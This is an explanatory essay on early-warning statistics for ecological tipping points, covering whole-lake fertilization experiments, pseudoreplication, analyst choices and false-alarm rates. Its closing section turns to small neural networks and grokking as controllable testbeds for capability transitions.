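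To measure the value of the alarm, an experimenter would have to compare stopping nutrient additions when the alarm fires with stopping them on a day unrelated to the lake's own statistics. One way is to fertilize similar lakes in pairs and randomly choose one lake in each pair whose alarm will end the additions to both. Both lakes then receive the same nutrients for the same number of days, but the stopping date is based on the statistics of only one. If those statistics carry useful information, the chosen lakes should bloom less often or less severely than their partners. Another group of lakes, fertilized all summer, would show the effect of stopping.

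The pairing also keeps a rule from looking better just because it triggers easily. An alarm that went off on the first day would prevent every bloom caused by the fertilizer, but it would do equally well in both lakes of a pair, so it would show no advantage. Early alarms are also a burden for managers, because stopping the nutrients may mean restricting farms or treating more sewage. In the earlier experiment, both pigment statistics in Peter Lake had shown significant rises within about two weeks of the first dose, more than 55 days before the bloom. Acting on them would have meant giving up most of a season's inputs to prevent a bloom still eight weeks away.

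Stopping nutrient additions when an alarm fires can work better than stopping on a fixed date only if the lakes differ in how soon they bloom. In practice they do differ, and *Early warnings of cyanobacterial blooms in lakes* (Wilkinson, Carpenter and colleagues, 2017) reports warnings from 1 to 61 days ahead.

Another group of lakes should have a simpler rule, such as stopping nutrient additions when chlorophyll reaches twice the level in the reference lake. Rising chlorophyll can set off the statistical alarm by itself. In a hypothetical lake, chlorophyll varies independently from day to day around 4 mg per cubic metre, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Fertilizer then raises the average by 0.15 a day for two weeks. Unless the analyst removes this trend, the standard deviation over a 28-day window rises from 0.5 to about 0.87 and the autocorrelation from zero to about 0.6, even though the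 lake recovers from disturbances as fast as before. The alarm could still be useful, but the manager might get the same warning by tracking the average. If the simpler rule prevented as many blooms with the same amount of nutrients added, managers would have no practical reason to compute the other statistics.

### When stopping is too late

Conditions in the 2015 test made it easier for a late halt to work. The researchers had complete control over the nutrient additions and could stop them in a day. Peter Lake also does not seem to store added phosphorus in a form that feeds the next year's algae. Its phosphorus averaged 13.7 mg per cubic metre in springs after fertilized summers and 13.3 in other springs, so Pace and colleagues treat each year as unaffected by earlier additions.

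This rapid return makes repeated experiments possible, but it also means the blooms were not lasting regime shifts. The test therefore could not show whether acting on an alarm keeps a lake from getting stuck in a murky state.

Lakes with a long history of pollution behave differently, because their sediments keep releasing phosphorus. Jeppesen and Dokulil (2005) report that lakes took 10 to 15 years to reach a new phosphorus equilibrium after the nutrient supply was reduced. *Evaluation of temporal and spatial indicators of regime shifts in shallow lakes* found that warnings in heavily enriched lakes came two weeks before bloom conditions on average. If such a lake completes 95% of the change in ten years, at a steady exponential rate, it completes about 1% in the first two weeks, so cutting the inflow when the warning came would do almost nothing to prevent the bloom. Fu (2026) found that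 after managers began cutting the external supply to Lake Wuli, a shallow subtropical lake, in 2002, phosphorus and chlorophyll fell significantly only in winter. This is a limited benefit, because the blooms that people most want to prevent come in summer.

A driver can also take a long time to subside, even when people decide quickly to stop it. Fertilizer already in farm soils keeps washing into a lake after farmers stop spreading it, just as the young bass in Peter Lake kept growing after the experimenters stopped adding adults. The warning has to come early enough to leave time to reach a decision, reduce the driver and let the lake respond.

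When that is impossible, managers can treat the algae directly, for instance by flushing the lake or adding algaecides or substances that make the algae clump and sink. Jacobs, van Voorn and colleagues (2023), in *Consequences of alternative stable states for short-term model-based control of cyanobacterial blooms*, found that the timing of such measures matters especially when a lake has alternative stable states. In the ball-and-valley picture, the algae return after a short treatment unless it has pushed the lake back over the ridge.

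Pace said early warnings would succeed only if they were followed by rapid cuts in nutrients or treatments for the algae, and added that "it would be better to reduce nutrient inputs from the start". According to the 2017 paper, it is also safer to build and maintain the resilience of a lake in good condition than to wait for a warning. Keeping nutrients low doesn't depend on detecting a tipping point in time, and it prevents a buildup of phosphorus in the sediment that stopping nutrient additions later can't quickly remove.

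## What one treated lake and one reference lake can show

The lake experiments produced thousands of measurements, but most of their comparisons involve one treated lake and one reference lake. Drake and Griffen starved thirty populations of water fleas, whereas ecologists added bass to only one lake, Peter Lake. However often they sampled it, something other than the bass could have made it diverge from Paul Lake, the reference lake.

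### Many samples from one lake

Hurlbert (1984), in *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments*, gave the name pseudoreplication to the error of running a statistical test for a treatment's effect without repeating the treatment, or with repeats that were not independent of one another. Of 101 sets of field experiments in his survey that used such tests, 48 made this error.

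Hurlbert illustrates it with a herbicide that has no effect on beetles. One half of a field happens to have 52 beetles per square metre and the other half 50. A researcher sprays one half, samples both, and applies a t test at the 5% level. The chance of wrongly finding an effect depends on the number of samples:

| Samples from each half | Chance of a false positive |
|---|---|
| 3 | 6% |
| 30 | 16% |
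| 100 | 42% |
| 300 | 88% |

The test correctly detects that the halves differ, but they differed before the spraying. If the researcher instead sprays small plots chosen at random across the whole field, the false-positive rate stays at 5% however many plots there are.

A sensor that records chlorophyll every five minutes takes 288 readings a day, so treating the readings as independent would soon make even a trivial difference between two lakes statistically significant. Checking beforehand that the lakes do not differ significantly does not solve this problem because, as Hurlbert points out, two lakes always differ, and a test that shows no significant difference had too few samples to detect it.

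### Testing the difference between the lakes

A before-after-control-impact comparison allows for permanent differences between sites. Stewart-Oaten, Murdoch and Parker (1986) proposed a version in *Environmental Impact Assessment* in which researchers sample both sites at the same times, before and after the treatment begins. For each date, they subtract the control site's value from the treated site's, then test whether the average difference changed between the two periods. If Peter Lake always has 2 mg more chlorophyll per cubic metre than Paul Lake, that gap is present in both periods and cancels out.

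In 1989 Carpenter and three colleagues proposed randomized intervention analysis, which replaces the t test with shuffling. Here is an invented example with ten weekly chlorophyll measurements, in mg per cubic metre, and fertilizer added from week 6:

| Week | Treated lake | Reference lake | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 8 | 5 | 3 |
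| 6 | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| 7 | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| 8 | 13 | 5 | 8 |
| 9 | 11 | 4 | 7 |
| 10 | 14 | 5 | 9 |

The average difference is 2.2 before the fertilizer and 6.8 after it, a rise of 4.6. The test assumes that if the fertilizer had no effect, the ten differences were equally likely to come in any order. There are 252 ways to split them between the two periods, with five in each. Two of these splits give a rise of at least 4.6, and two give a fall at least as large, so the p-value is 4/252, or 1.6%. For longer records, analysts use a large random sample of splits instead of counting them all.

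The test's weak point is its assumption that every order is equally likely. Suppose nobody adds fertilizer and the difference between the lakes drifts steadily from 0 in week 1 to 9 in week 10. Only 2 of the 252 arrangements give a change between the two halves as large as the observed one, so the change counts as significant (p = 0.8%) even though nothing particular happened between weeks 5 and 6.

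Autocorrelation produces such drifts by chance. If a share φ of each deviation carries over to the next sample, the variance of an average over a long record is (1 + φ)/(1 − φ) times what it would be for independent samples. Shuffling destroys the carry-over, so the test omits this extra variance. The false-positive rate of a nominal 5% test rises to about 15% when φ is 0.3, 26% when it is 0.5, and 51% when it is 0.8. Pace and colleagues fitted a weekly model for Peter Lake in which φ is 0.795. The difference between two lakes may carry over less, because the lakes share some of their slow variation, but it is unlikely to be independent from week to week.

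This property is awkward in a test for early warnings because critical slowing down increases autocorrelation. Applying the test to a rolling statistic would be worse, because successive windows overlap. *Assessing effects of unreplicated perturbations* argues that analysts who use randomization tests still need to check their assumptions.

### How often the test finds something in untreated pairs

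Murtaugh (2001), in *On Rejection Rates of Paired Intervention Analysis*, measured the false-positive rate on real data. He collected 154 pairs of ecological time series, 61 of them from pairs in which neither site had received a treatment. For those he pretended that a treatment had begun halfway through. These are the shares of pairs in which each method found a significant change at the 5% level:

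| Method | Untreated pairs | Pairs with one treated site |
|---|---|---|
| Randomized intervention analysis | 20% | 30% |
| Corrected for autocorrelation | 15% | 28% |
| Corrected for other changes over time | 0% | 14–15% |

Correcting for autocorrelation removed only a third of the excess false positives. Murtaugh attributes the main problem to the assumption that the two sites would have followed parallel courses without the treatment, which real sites don't do. For example, one lake may have a strong seasonal cycle and its neighbour a weak one, so the difference between them changes with the season. The method in the last row estimates how much each site's average shifts over time even without treatment, but it does so from only three averages, and Murtaugh considers it too weak to detect many real effects.

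Stewart-Oaten and colleagues had recognised that their method requires a constant average difference between the lakes. Sometimes a change of scale can make the difference constant. If chlorophyll doubles in both lakes in midsummer, from 6 and 4 to 12 and 8, the difference doubles too, but the difference between the logarithms stays the same. No change of scale helps when the two lakes respond differently to the season.

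Murtaugh concluded that it may be best to abandon significance tests for such data and rely on graphs, expert judgement, common sense and smaller experiments that researchers can replicate. Stewart-Oaten and colleagues had already objected to a similar proposal from Hurlbert. They argued that a conclusion drawn from a graph needs at least as many assumptions as a test, and that those assumptions are harder to see.

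### What Paul Lake can rule out

A warm spell, a storm or a wet month that washes nutrients off the surrounding land should affect both Peter Lake and Paul Lake, so none of these is a good explanation for a statistic that rises only in Peter Lake. This is a considerable advantage over studying a single lake, where weather is always a possible cause.

Comparison with a reference lake can't separate the effect of the treatment from that of a chance event in the treated lake alone, such as a disease among its fish or a faulty sensor. Hurlbert calls such accidents "nondemonic intrusion". He imagines an experiment on the pesticide DDT in which someone leaves a bottle of formaldehyde open near the untreated aquaria. The fumes harm the algae there, and the researchers conclude that DDT stimulates photosynthesis. Mixing treated and untreated aquaria along the bench would prevent this mistake, but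 that isn't possible with only one lake of each kind.

How serious this is depends on how often such events happen. If something unusual affects Peter Lake alone in one summer out of ten, the chance that it happens at least once during a three-summer experiment is 27%. The chance that it would be mistaken for an early warning is lower, because it would also have to push the statistics in the predicted direction at about the right time.

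Differences between the lakes, such as their size and original fish, are harder to account for. Comparing the lakes before and after the treatment removes any constant difference between them, but the same weather can affect them differently. For example, the cold spell that caused the 2011 false alarm in Peter Lake's minnow catches caused no similar alarm in Paul Lake.

### The case for treating a single lake

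Hurlbert wrote that replication is often impossible or undesirable in experiments on whole lakes, and that an unreplicated experiment may be the best option when replication is very costly or when researchers expect a large effect. He objected to significance tests that give the results of such experiments "an unmerited veneer of rigor".

Small replicated experiments, such as those in bottles of lake water, leave out bass and the sediment that releases phosphorus for years. Replicating a whole-lake experiment takes more than a second pair of lakes. In *Replication and Treatment Strength in Whole-Lake Experiments*, Carpenter examined how many lakes it would take to detect a change in algal production after a change in predatory fish. The designs he considered included five treated and five reference ecosystems, with tenfold changes in predator mass sustained for at least three to five years.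 Two lakes per treatment would reveal only very large effects, so many ecologists have preferred to treat one lake strongly enough that the result is obvious without a statistical test.

That strategy works better for detecting a bloom than for detecting its warning signs. Enough fertilizer can raise chlorophyll far above the lake's natural range. But an early warning is useful only if it comes while the lake still looks fairly normal, so researchers have to distinguish it from ordinary variation.

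The ecologist Oksanen went further in 2001, calling pseudoreplication a "pseudoissue". In Oksanen's view, a researcher testing a theory's prediction only has to see whether it comes true. One treated and one control system, assigned at random, are normally enough for this, and others can later combine many such experiments in a meta-analysis.

Hurlbert answered in *On misinterpretations of pseudoreplication and related matters* that two systems always differ, so a test with enough measurements is almost certain to find a significant difference. Because that difference will be in the predicted direction half the time, a false theory has about a 50% chance of seeming to be confirmed, compared with 2.5% in a properly replicated test at the 5% level. He added that a meta-analysis of very noisy experiments is noisy too.

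The 50% figure applies to a simple comparison of two lakes. Early-warning theory predicts more specifically that a statistic will rise after the treatment begins and before the lake changes state. A constant difference between the lakes would not produce that sequence, but a difference that grows over time could.

Stewart-Oaten and colleagues defended single comparisons on different grounds. Someone assessing a power plant wants to know only how that plant affected its stretch of coast, and does not need a random sample of coasts to find out. The same argument applies to whether fertilizer made chlorophyll more variable in Peter Lake. But ecologists test early-warning signals in Peter Lake because they hope to use them in other lakes, so they need to test the signals there too.

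### Six fertilized lake-years

Repeating the experiment can help distinguish a real warning from luck. If luck alone gave a correct warning half the time, which is Hurlbert's 50%, five independent trials would all give correct warnings about 3% of the time.

Wilkinson and colleagues combined data from six whole-lake nutrient additions, counting each lake in each summer as one lake-year. They used the quickest detection method to identify when the standard deviation or autocorrelation of algal pigments and dissolved oxygen had diverged from that of the reference lake. Blooms occurred in five of the six lake-years. At a 2017 conference, they reported that at least one indicator preceded the chlorophyll peak in all but one instance. *Early warning signals precede cyanobacterial blooms in multiple whole‐lake experiments*, published in 2018, reports a warning in all instances, between 1 and 57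 days before a bloom. Because there were only five blooms, reclassifying one changes the detection rate by 20 percentage points.

"At least one indicator" is also a generous standard, because two statistics for each of two pigments and oxygen give six chances of a warning. If each had a 20% chance of a false alarm in a given summer, independently of the others, there would be at least one false alarm in 74% of summers, and all five blooms would have a "warning" by chance 22% of the time. The real indicators are correlated, which makes a chance warning less likely in a single summer, but the number of successes still means little without a false-alarm rate. Only one fertilized lake-year had no bloom, which is too little evidence to estimate that rate.

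In the conference report, more warning signals appeared before larger blooms, a pattern that is harder to explain by the number of indicators. This suggests that the signals responded to something real, although a larger bloom may involve a larger early rise in algae. Both versions also report that the indicators could rank lakes by resilience, but the published paper limits this to large differences.

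### Alarm rates with and without fertilizer

Buelo, Pace and colleagues provided the missing comparison in *Evaluating the performance of temporal and spatial early warning statistics*. They fertilized a lake in 2019, monitored an adjacent reference lake, and combined the results with earlier records from summers with and without added nutrients. They used quickest detection to raise alarms from chlorophyll, phycocyanin, dissolved oxygen and pH data. They counted an alarm as true if it came while nutrients were pushing the lake towards a bloom, and as false otherwise.

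For the rolling standard deviation, the true-alarm rate was 2.5 to 8.3 times the false-alarm rate, depending on the variable. If one monitored lake in ten is heading for a bloom, an alarm would raise the probability of a bloom from 10% to 22% with the weakest variable and to 48% with the strongest. That could justify extra sampling or a notice to swimmers, but probably not an expensive intervention. The ratio also doesn't show how many blooms go undetected, since true and false rates of 5% and 2% give the same ratio of 2.5 as rates of 75% and 30%.

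Rolling autocorrelation did much worse. Its alarm rates were far lower, and no variable had a higher rate of true alarms than of false ones, so an autocorrelation alarm was no evidence that a bloom was coming.

Slower recovery should raise both the standard deviation and the autocorrelation, but larger shocks or growth in the algae can raise the standard deviation alone. The standard deviation may therefore have been a useful sign of a fertilized lake without measuring critical slowing down. Autocorrelation is harder to estimate from a short window, so its failure as a warning does not prove that recovery stayed fast.

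The spatial standard deviation and Moran's I, a measure of the correlation between nearby points, also gave little warning in 2019. Butitta and colleagues had found both signals before the earlier bloom in Peter Lake, and the method had looked promising based on that one experiment.

According to the published code of Buelo and colleagues, two other spatial statistics did differ between the lakes before the bloom. For dissolved oxygen and pH, the fertilized lake had lower skewness and higher kurtosis (heavier tails), even after adjusting for autocorrelation. But this test compares the lakes only between the start of fertilization and the bloom, so it would give the same result if the lakes had always differed.

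### The same lakes in different summers

Repeating the experiment over several summers protects well against chance events. An unusual event that affects a lake in one summer out of ten is very unlikely to occur in all five fertilized summers. But a lake keeps its depth, its shape and many of its species from year to year. If one of these features makes warning signals unusually easy to detect in its chlorophyll, the results from every summer will overstate how well the indicators work in other lakes.

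Suppose that six lake-years come from two lakes in three summers each, and that results from the same lake have a correlation of 0.5. For estimating an average across lakes in general, they are worth:

6/(1 + 2 × 0.5) = 3 independent trials

Ten summers in each lake would be worth only 3.6, and more summers could never bring the total above 4. The correlation is invented, and the real one could be lower. For example, Peter Lake seems to carry little added phosphorus over to the next year, which removes one source of dependence between summers.

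Two lakes fertilized in the same summer have the same weather and may be compared with the same reference lake. If Paul Lake happens to vary less than usual that year, both treated lakes will look unusually variable by comparison, and this one chance event can produce two false alarms. Using several reference lakes would reduce this risk.

An experimenter can test several lakes without repeating a treatment, by giving each lake a different dose of phosphorus and fitting a line relating the response to the dose. The scatter of the lakes around the line indicates how much they vary for other reasons, which an experimenter cannot estimate from a single treated lake. Hurlbert's 1984 definition implied that a valid test always requires repeated treatments, but he corrected it in his reply to Oksanen.

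## How analysts' choices change the result

Good controls do not settle a test by themselves, because an analyst still has to turn the measurements into an alarm or no alarm. In the fertilized lakes, for example, alarms from the rolling standard deviation were informative and alarms from autocorrelation were not. The statistic is one of at least six choices, and each has several reasonable options:

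| Choice | Three options |
|---|---|
| Variable | chlorophyll, dissolved oxygen, pH |
| Start and end of the record | everything before the shift, the last ten years before it, everything up to a year before it |
| Removal of slow trends | none, a straight line, a smooth curve |
| Window length | 25%, 50% or 75% of the record |
| Statistic | standard deviation, autocorrelation, skewness |
| Trend test and threshold | any positive Kendall's tau, a tau significant at 5%, a value two standard deviations above the running mean |

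Three options at each of six steps give 3⁶, or 729, different analyses. Trying two bandwidths for the smooth curve, which control how closely it follows the data, raises the number to 972. In practice, analysts have more options than this. In their 2012 guide, Dakos and colleagues list 17 indicators and methods and say there is no clear framework for applying them.

If each of the 729 analyses had a 5% chance of a false positive, about 36 of them on average would signal a collapse in a record from a stable lake. An analyst can raise the false-positive rate without running them all. Suppose the standard deviation shows no trend, and the analyst then notices a seasonal cycle, removes it and finds a rise. The correction is sensible, but the analyst would probably have stopped if the first result had been a rise. If each test has a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one is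 almost 10% with two independent tests and 23% with five. The statisticians Gelman and Loken called this problem the garden of forking paths. It arises even when the analyst runs only one analysis, if different data would have led to a different choice of analysis.

*Same data, different analysts* (2025) measured how much such choices matter in ecology generally. The project gave each of 174 teams one of two datasets and a fixed question. One question was how grass cover affects the number of eucalyptus seedlings. About a third of the 85 usable answers were statistically significant, some positive and some negative. The other question was whether blue tit nestlings grow less when they have more siblings. The average answer was clearly yes, but estimates ranged from a large effect to almost none, and some were statistically significant in the opposite direction. Peer reviewers did not give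 worse ratings to analyses far from the average, so expert review would not have caught them. The teams were free to choose which other variables to include, whereas most analysts of early-warning signals follow a similar procedure, so results for those signals may vary less.

### Removing too little trend or too much

Jäger and Füllsack showed that a trend left in the data can produce a false warning. They simulated twelve smooth curves of growth and decay and added random noise, either constant in size or proportional to the value. The noise never carried over from one step to the next, so there was no recovery to slow down. Even so, the standard deviation and autocorrelation both rose clearly in eleven of the combinations of curve and noise.

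The cause is the same as in the hypothetical fertilized lake described earlier, where a rising average alone raised both the standard deviation and the autocorrelation. One of the curves grows with the square of time, rising from 0 to 1 over 10,000 steps. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.01, and the window is 500 steps long. The curve is almost flat in the first window but climbs by almost 0.1 in the last, which raises the standard deviation from about 0.01 to 0.03 and the autocorrelation from about zero to 0.89.

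All the detrending methods that Jäger and Füllsack tried removed these false signals, but rescaling the data did not. Likewise, they found that both statistics rose in the raw record of global surface temperature but not after detrending. They conclude that analysts must always detrend, but they leave open whether detrending can also remove a true signal.

Removing a trend from the data can also weaken the warning signal. Suppose the autocorrelation of a lake's daily chlorophyll rises from 0.5 to 0.95 as the lake loses stability. In the autoregressive model from the first section, the variance then rises from 1.3σ² to 10.3σ². If the analyst subtracts an 11-day moving average centred on each day, the remaining variance barely changes, from 0.94σ² to 0.95σ². The autocorrelation still rises, but only from 0.28 to 0.50. Slowing down appears as long, slow fluctuations, and subtracting a short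 moving average removes them along with the trend. Dakos and colleagues warn against this and recommend repeating the analysis with many bandwidths and window lengths.

### Overlapping windows make chance trends look significant

Many analysts test Kendall's tau for significance with the Mann-Kendall test, which in its original form assumes that successive values are independent. Values from a rolling window are far from independent because the windows overlap. In a record of 100 measurements with a window of 50, there are 51 windows, and each shares 49 of its 50 measurements with the next. Only the first and last windows have no data in common. The record therefore contains about two separate estimates of the variance, and the other 49 values mostly change gradually from the first estimate to the second. If the second happens to be higher, most of the changes are upward and tau is large.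 The original test still treats all 51 values as independent, so any tau above about 0.19 counts as significant.

Gamot, Thibeau--Sutre and Van Dooren (2026), in *On the robustness of Mann-Kendall tests used to forecast critical transitions*, measured the false-positive rate by simulating systems that stayed at a constant distance from a tipping point. With the commonly recommended window of half the record, a nominal 5% test gave a significant trend in more than half of these systems. Even with windows of 5% of the record, the false-positive rate was well above 5%. Two modified tests that correct for autocorrelation gave fewer false positives than the original, but still far too many.

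These error rates include downward trends, which nobody would take for a warning. Upward and downward trends are equally likely in a stable system, so the rate of false warnings is about half as high. With the usual window, it is still more than 25%, at least ten times the test's nominal rate of 2.5%.

Moving the window several steps at a time reduced the error but did not eliminate it. A window half the length of the record that moves by 5% of the record each time leaves only 11 values. Longer records did not eliminate the error either. The type of bifurcation and the choice between variance and autocorrelation made little difference, because the errors come mainly from the windows.

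The problem is less serious in the yeast experiments with rising dilution and falling sucrose, which calculated each day's value from 20 replicate populations and so had no overlapping windows. But Gamot and colleagues list the 2025 experiment on epidemics in water fleas among the studies that used a modified Mann-Kendall test. The test may therefore have produced some of the warnings in that experiment's cool populations, which were not approaching an epidemic.

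### Choosing a record because of how it ends

Analysts can bias a result through their choice of records. Boettiger and Hastings found rising variance and autocorrelation in simulated populations that collapsed purely by chance.

A follow-up, *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013), extends the point to large chance swings that do not end in collapse. These also raise the variance. Someone who picks a lake because its chlorophyll levels have been unusual, and then tests for a rise in variance, is likely to find one.

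Boettiger and Hastings compare the mistake to one in a criminal case that the California Supreme Court decided in 1968. An expert witness calculated that a random person had less than a 1 in 12 million chance of matching the culprit's description, and the lower courts convicted a man who matched. But a city of millions may contain several matching people, so a match alone does not make guilt nearly certain. Similarly, stable lakes that show a signal by chance can outnumber collapsing ones.

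### How often an alarm is right

In the *Didinium* experiment, the better composites detected up to 65% of collapses and gave false alarms in about 10% of controls. Suppose a method performs this well in the field and 5% of the monitored populations are heading for collapse. Of every 1,000 populations, it would detect 32 or 33 of the 50 heading for collapse and give false alarms for 95 of the other 950. Only about one alarm in four would be correct.

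Both error rates come from a small experiment, so they are imprecise. One false alarm in ten controls is compatible with a true rate of 1% or of 45%. An alarm would be right 77% of the time if the rate were 1%, but only 7% of the time if it were 45%. For an alarm to be right more than half the time, the false-alarm rate would have to be below 3.4%, and confirming a rate that low takes far more than ten controls.

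Trying several analyses makes each alarm less trustworthy. If an analyst runs three independent analyses with the same error rates and accepts an alarm from any of them, the detection rate rises from 65% to 96%, but the false-alarm rate rises from 10% to 27%, and only 16% of alarms are correct.

The last number in the calculation, the share of systems heading for collapse, is also hard to find. Gilarranz, Narwani and colleagues (2022) published what they describe as the first global assessment of regime shifts in lakes, *Regime shifts, trends, and variability of lake productivity at a global scale*. Before that, a manager had little basis for choosing between a base rate of 1% and one of 20%. With the *Didinium* error rates, an alarm would be right 6% of the time at a base rate of 1% and 62% of the time at 20%.

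### Lakes that nobody manipulated

In *Evaluating early-warning indicators of critical transitions in natural aquatic ecosystems*, Gsell, Scharfenberger and colleagues (2016) tested the standard methods on five well-studied lakes in Europe and the United States that had undergone sudden, lasting changes. They chose 14 variables that should have been involved in these changes, such as the biomass of particular plankton, and ended each record at the shift. Two variables had shifted twice, which gave 16 records. For each record, they calculated the trends in autocorrelation, standard deviation, skewness and the ratio of slow to fast variation.

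At least one statistic moved in the predicted direction in 14 of the 16 records, which is about what chance would give. If each trend were equally likely to go either way, four independent statistics would produce at least one correct trend in 15 of 16 records. The spectral ratio and autocorrelation rose in the same ten records, so the four statistics were closer to three independent ones, which would be expected to produce a correct trend in 14. Standard deviation and autocorrelation rose together in five records, against four expected by chance.

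Gsell and colleagues also compared the 64 trends with trends from simulated stable records, using many window lengths. Only three trends were significant for more than half of the window lengths, and 32 were not significant for any. Sampling every two weeks instead of monthly made no detectable difference. Gsell and colleagues had no comparable lakes without a shift, so they could not measure how often the statistics correctly gave no alarm.

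O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, used plankton data from nine lakes. Of the records, 44 led up to a critical transition, by which they mean a fold, and 242 did not. They tried 16 combinations of methods for removing trends and seasons, and chose the one that gave the most correct predictions in the lakes with transitions. A manager could not choose this way, because it requires knowing the outcome. The best combination also differed between early-warning methods, so no single way of preparing the data suited them all.

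Even with this advantage, most methods did no better than chance. The most successful combined several species and added each new observation to all the earlier data instead of using a rolling window. They classified 59% of cases correctly with monthly data and 71% with yearly data, but the uncertainty ranges of both figures included 50%. Rolling-window statistics for single species classified only 29% of cases correctly with yearly data.

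In *Ecosystem metabolism as an early warning indicator of lake algal blooms*, Tassone, Foster and colleagues (2026) estimated photosynthesis and respiration in eight US lakes and found that signals from these rates preceded 86% of blooms. A threshold rule detected more blooms than trends in Kendall's tau did, earlier and with fewer false alarms, so the choice of alarm rule alone changed how useful the data were. However, water temperature and chlorophyll were better indicators than the metabolic rates. Batt likewise found in the bass experiment that direct sensor readings outperformed metabolism.

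*Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* reports that a simple measurement, a fall in average hive temperature, also separated collapsing honey bee colonies from survivors slightly better than the standard statistics, variance and autocorrelation. None of the three separated them well.

### Machine-learning classifiers

A classifier seems to avoid many of these choices. Instead of picking a statistic and a threshold, researchers train a neural network to distinguish simulated records that end in a tipping point from those that don't. *From trends to optimized forecasts* (2026), a review, reports that such models can give earlier warnings than critical slowing down but remain prone to false positives, especially in cases unlike their training data.

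O'Brien and colleagues tested one called EWSNet on their lakes. They used two versions, one trained on records in their original units and one on records rescaled to run from 1 to 2. The last column of this table applies the 5% base rate from the earlier calculation:

| Version | Data | Transitions detected | Other records with no alarm | Alarms that would be right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original units | monthly | 92% | 20% | 6% |
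| Original units | yearly | 88% | 6% | 5% |
| Rescaled | monthly | 12% | 77% | 3% |
| Rescaled | yearly | 8% | 97% | 12% |

With the lake data in their original units, the classifier gave an alarm for almost every record, whether or not a transition followed. After rescaling, it gave few alarms and missed nearly all the transitions. Rescaling adds no information about the lake, yet it reversed most of the results. The classifier's developers advise retraining it for each lake, but O'Brien and colleagues did not because they wanted to test it as a general tool. Retraining might help, but it requires realistic simulations of the lake, and someone who has those may not need a generic indicator.

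*Echoes Before Collapse* (2025) describes a classifier that looks for flickering between two states. It averages the results from six window lengths, so the choice of window matters less. The researchers also tested it on simulated records in which rolling variance rises without any flickering, a case chosen to be hard for the usual indicators. In real data, the classifier warned of three transitions but missed two others, in dormouse populations that had fluctuated less beforehand. Real records without a transition would be needed to estimate its false-alarm rate in the field.

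### Were the shifts critical transitions at all?

Defenders of the indicators can reply that many of these lakes never went through the kind of change the theory describes. A lake can change abruptly because its nutrient supply does, without first losing stability. Boettiger, Ross and Hastings (2013) had already pointed out in *Early warning signals* that regime shifts and critical slowing down can each occur without the other. Gsell and colleagues acknowledge that expert knowledge suggested critical transitions were likely in their five lakes but could not prove that they had occurred.

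O'Brien and colleagues looked directly for critical transitions in the plant and animal plankton of nine lakes. They required an abrupt change both over time and in response to gradually changing conditions, as well as two distinct typical levels of plankton. Only four of the 18 cases, one for each group in each lake, met these criteria, and no lake had a critical transition in both groups.

This reply is a good defence of the theory, but it is less useful to a manager, who would have to know what kind of shift is coming before deciding whether to trust the warning. It also does not fully explain the poor results, because O'Brien and colleagues scored the methods on exactly those four transitions. The best all-round indicator, which tracks the most strongly autocorrelated combination of species, detected 62% of them in monthly data but gave false alarms in 51% of the other records.

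The scoring may still have been too harsh. O'Brien and colleagues call their classification a best guess, since only experiments or models can confirm a fold. If a lake slowed down before a gentler transition, they would have counted the warning as a false alarm. They also treated every plankton genus in a group as representative of the whole group's transition, although some genera may not slow down at all. Boerlijst and colleagues had shown that even in simple models, the signal can be absent from the variable being measured. Even so, according to *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, a 2026 review, theory gives stronger reason to expect critical slowing down in shallow lakes than in any other ecosystem. If the methods require more knowledge than scientists have about some of the world's best-monitored lakes, they will rarely be usable elsewhere.

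### Limiting the choices

The simplest remedy is to write down all six choices before knowing the outcome, as the team that fertilized Peter Lake in 2015 did with its alarm limits. Dakos and colleagues set out a fixed order of steps: prepare the data, remove trends, calculate the indicators, check how sensitive they are to the settings, and test their significance. A fixed protocol prevents an analyst from adjusting the method to the result, but it can still include a poor choice, such as a Mann-Kendall test on overlapping windows.

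Surrogate data can replace that test. The analyst fits a stable autoregressive model to the record, simulates perhaps 1,000 records from it, and calculates tau for each one with the same windows. If 200 of them have a larger tau than the real record, the p-value is 20%. Overlap between windows is not a problem here because it affects the real and simulated records equally. But the analyst also has to choose how to generate the surrogates. *Subtle methodological variations substantially impact correlation test results in ecological time series* compared 30 combinations of statistics and surrogate methods on simulated two-species data and found that error rates depended strongly on such details. Shuffling the data, which destroys its autocorrelation, was particularly risky.

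When several options are equally defensible, an analyst can run all of them and report the full range of results, a practice known as multiverse analysis. The 729 results all come from one lake, so they are not independent confirmations. If 60% of them give an alarm, the analyst has to run the same 729 analyses on each surrogate record for comparison. If one stable surrogate in five also gives alarms in at least 60% of the analyses, the lake's result is weak evidence, however many analyses agree.

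The most convincing check is to choose a method on one set of systems and apply it unchanged to another. For example, this would show whether the best of the 127 composites in the *Didinium* experiment was better than the rest or came out ahead by chance. The new systems have to be separate lakes or populations, because different species from one lake share the same transition. The 44 transition records in the nine-lake study therefore amount to four cases. Choosing a method on two of those cases would leave two for testing, and a method that detects transitions no better than a coin toss would get both right a quarter of the time.

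## Small AI models whose capability transitions can be produced at will

The lake studies had few collapses to test on, and researchers could rarely tell what kind of transition each one was. Small neural networks are easier to experiment on. A researcher can train a hundred nearly identical networks on one graphics card, save each one's complete state at any moment, rerun it with a single change, and build versions in which the transition being studied cannot happen. Such tests are useful to AI developers, who want a precursor indicator, a measurement that changes before a capability of concern appears.

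A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. The loss measures how wrong the network's outputs are, and training lowers it by changing the weights slightly over many steps. The random seed determines the starting weights and the order of the examples, so runs that differ only in their seed are replicates, like flasks of the same yeast. A capability transition is a rapid rise in performance on a task as training proceeds or as the data or network size changes.

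### Memorising first, generalising later

In *Grokking* (2022), Power, Burda and colleagues trained small networks to complete tables of arithmetic in which numbers wrap around, as hours do on a clock. In addition modulo 97, for example, 90 + 10 gives 3. They trained each network on part of a table and tested it on the rest. In one run on division modulo 97, a network trained on half the table got nearly all of that half right within 1,000 steps. It showed almost no ability on the other half until step 100,000 and took close to a million steps to master it. They called this delayed generalisation grokking.

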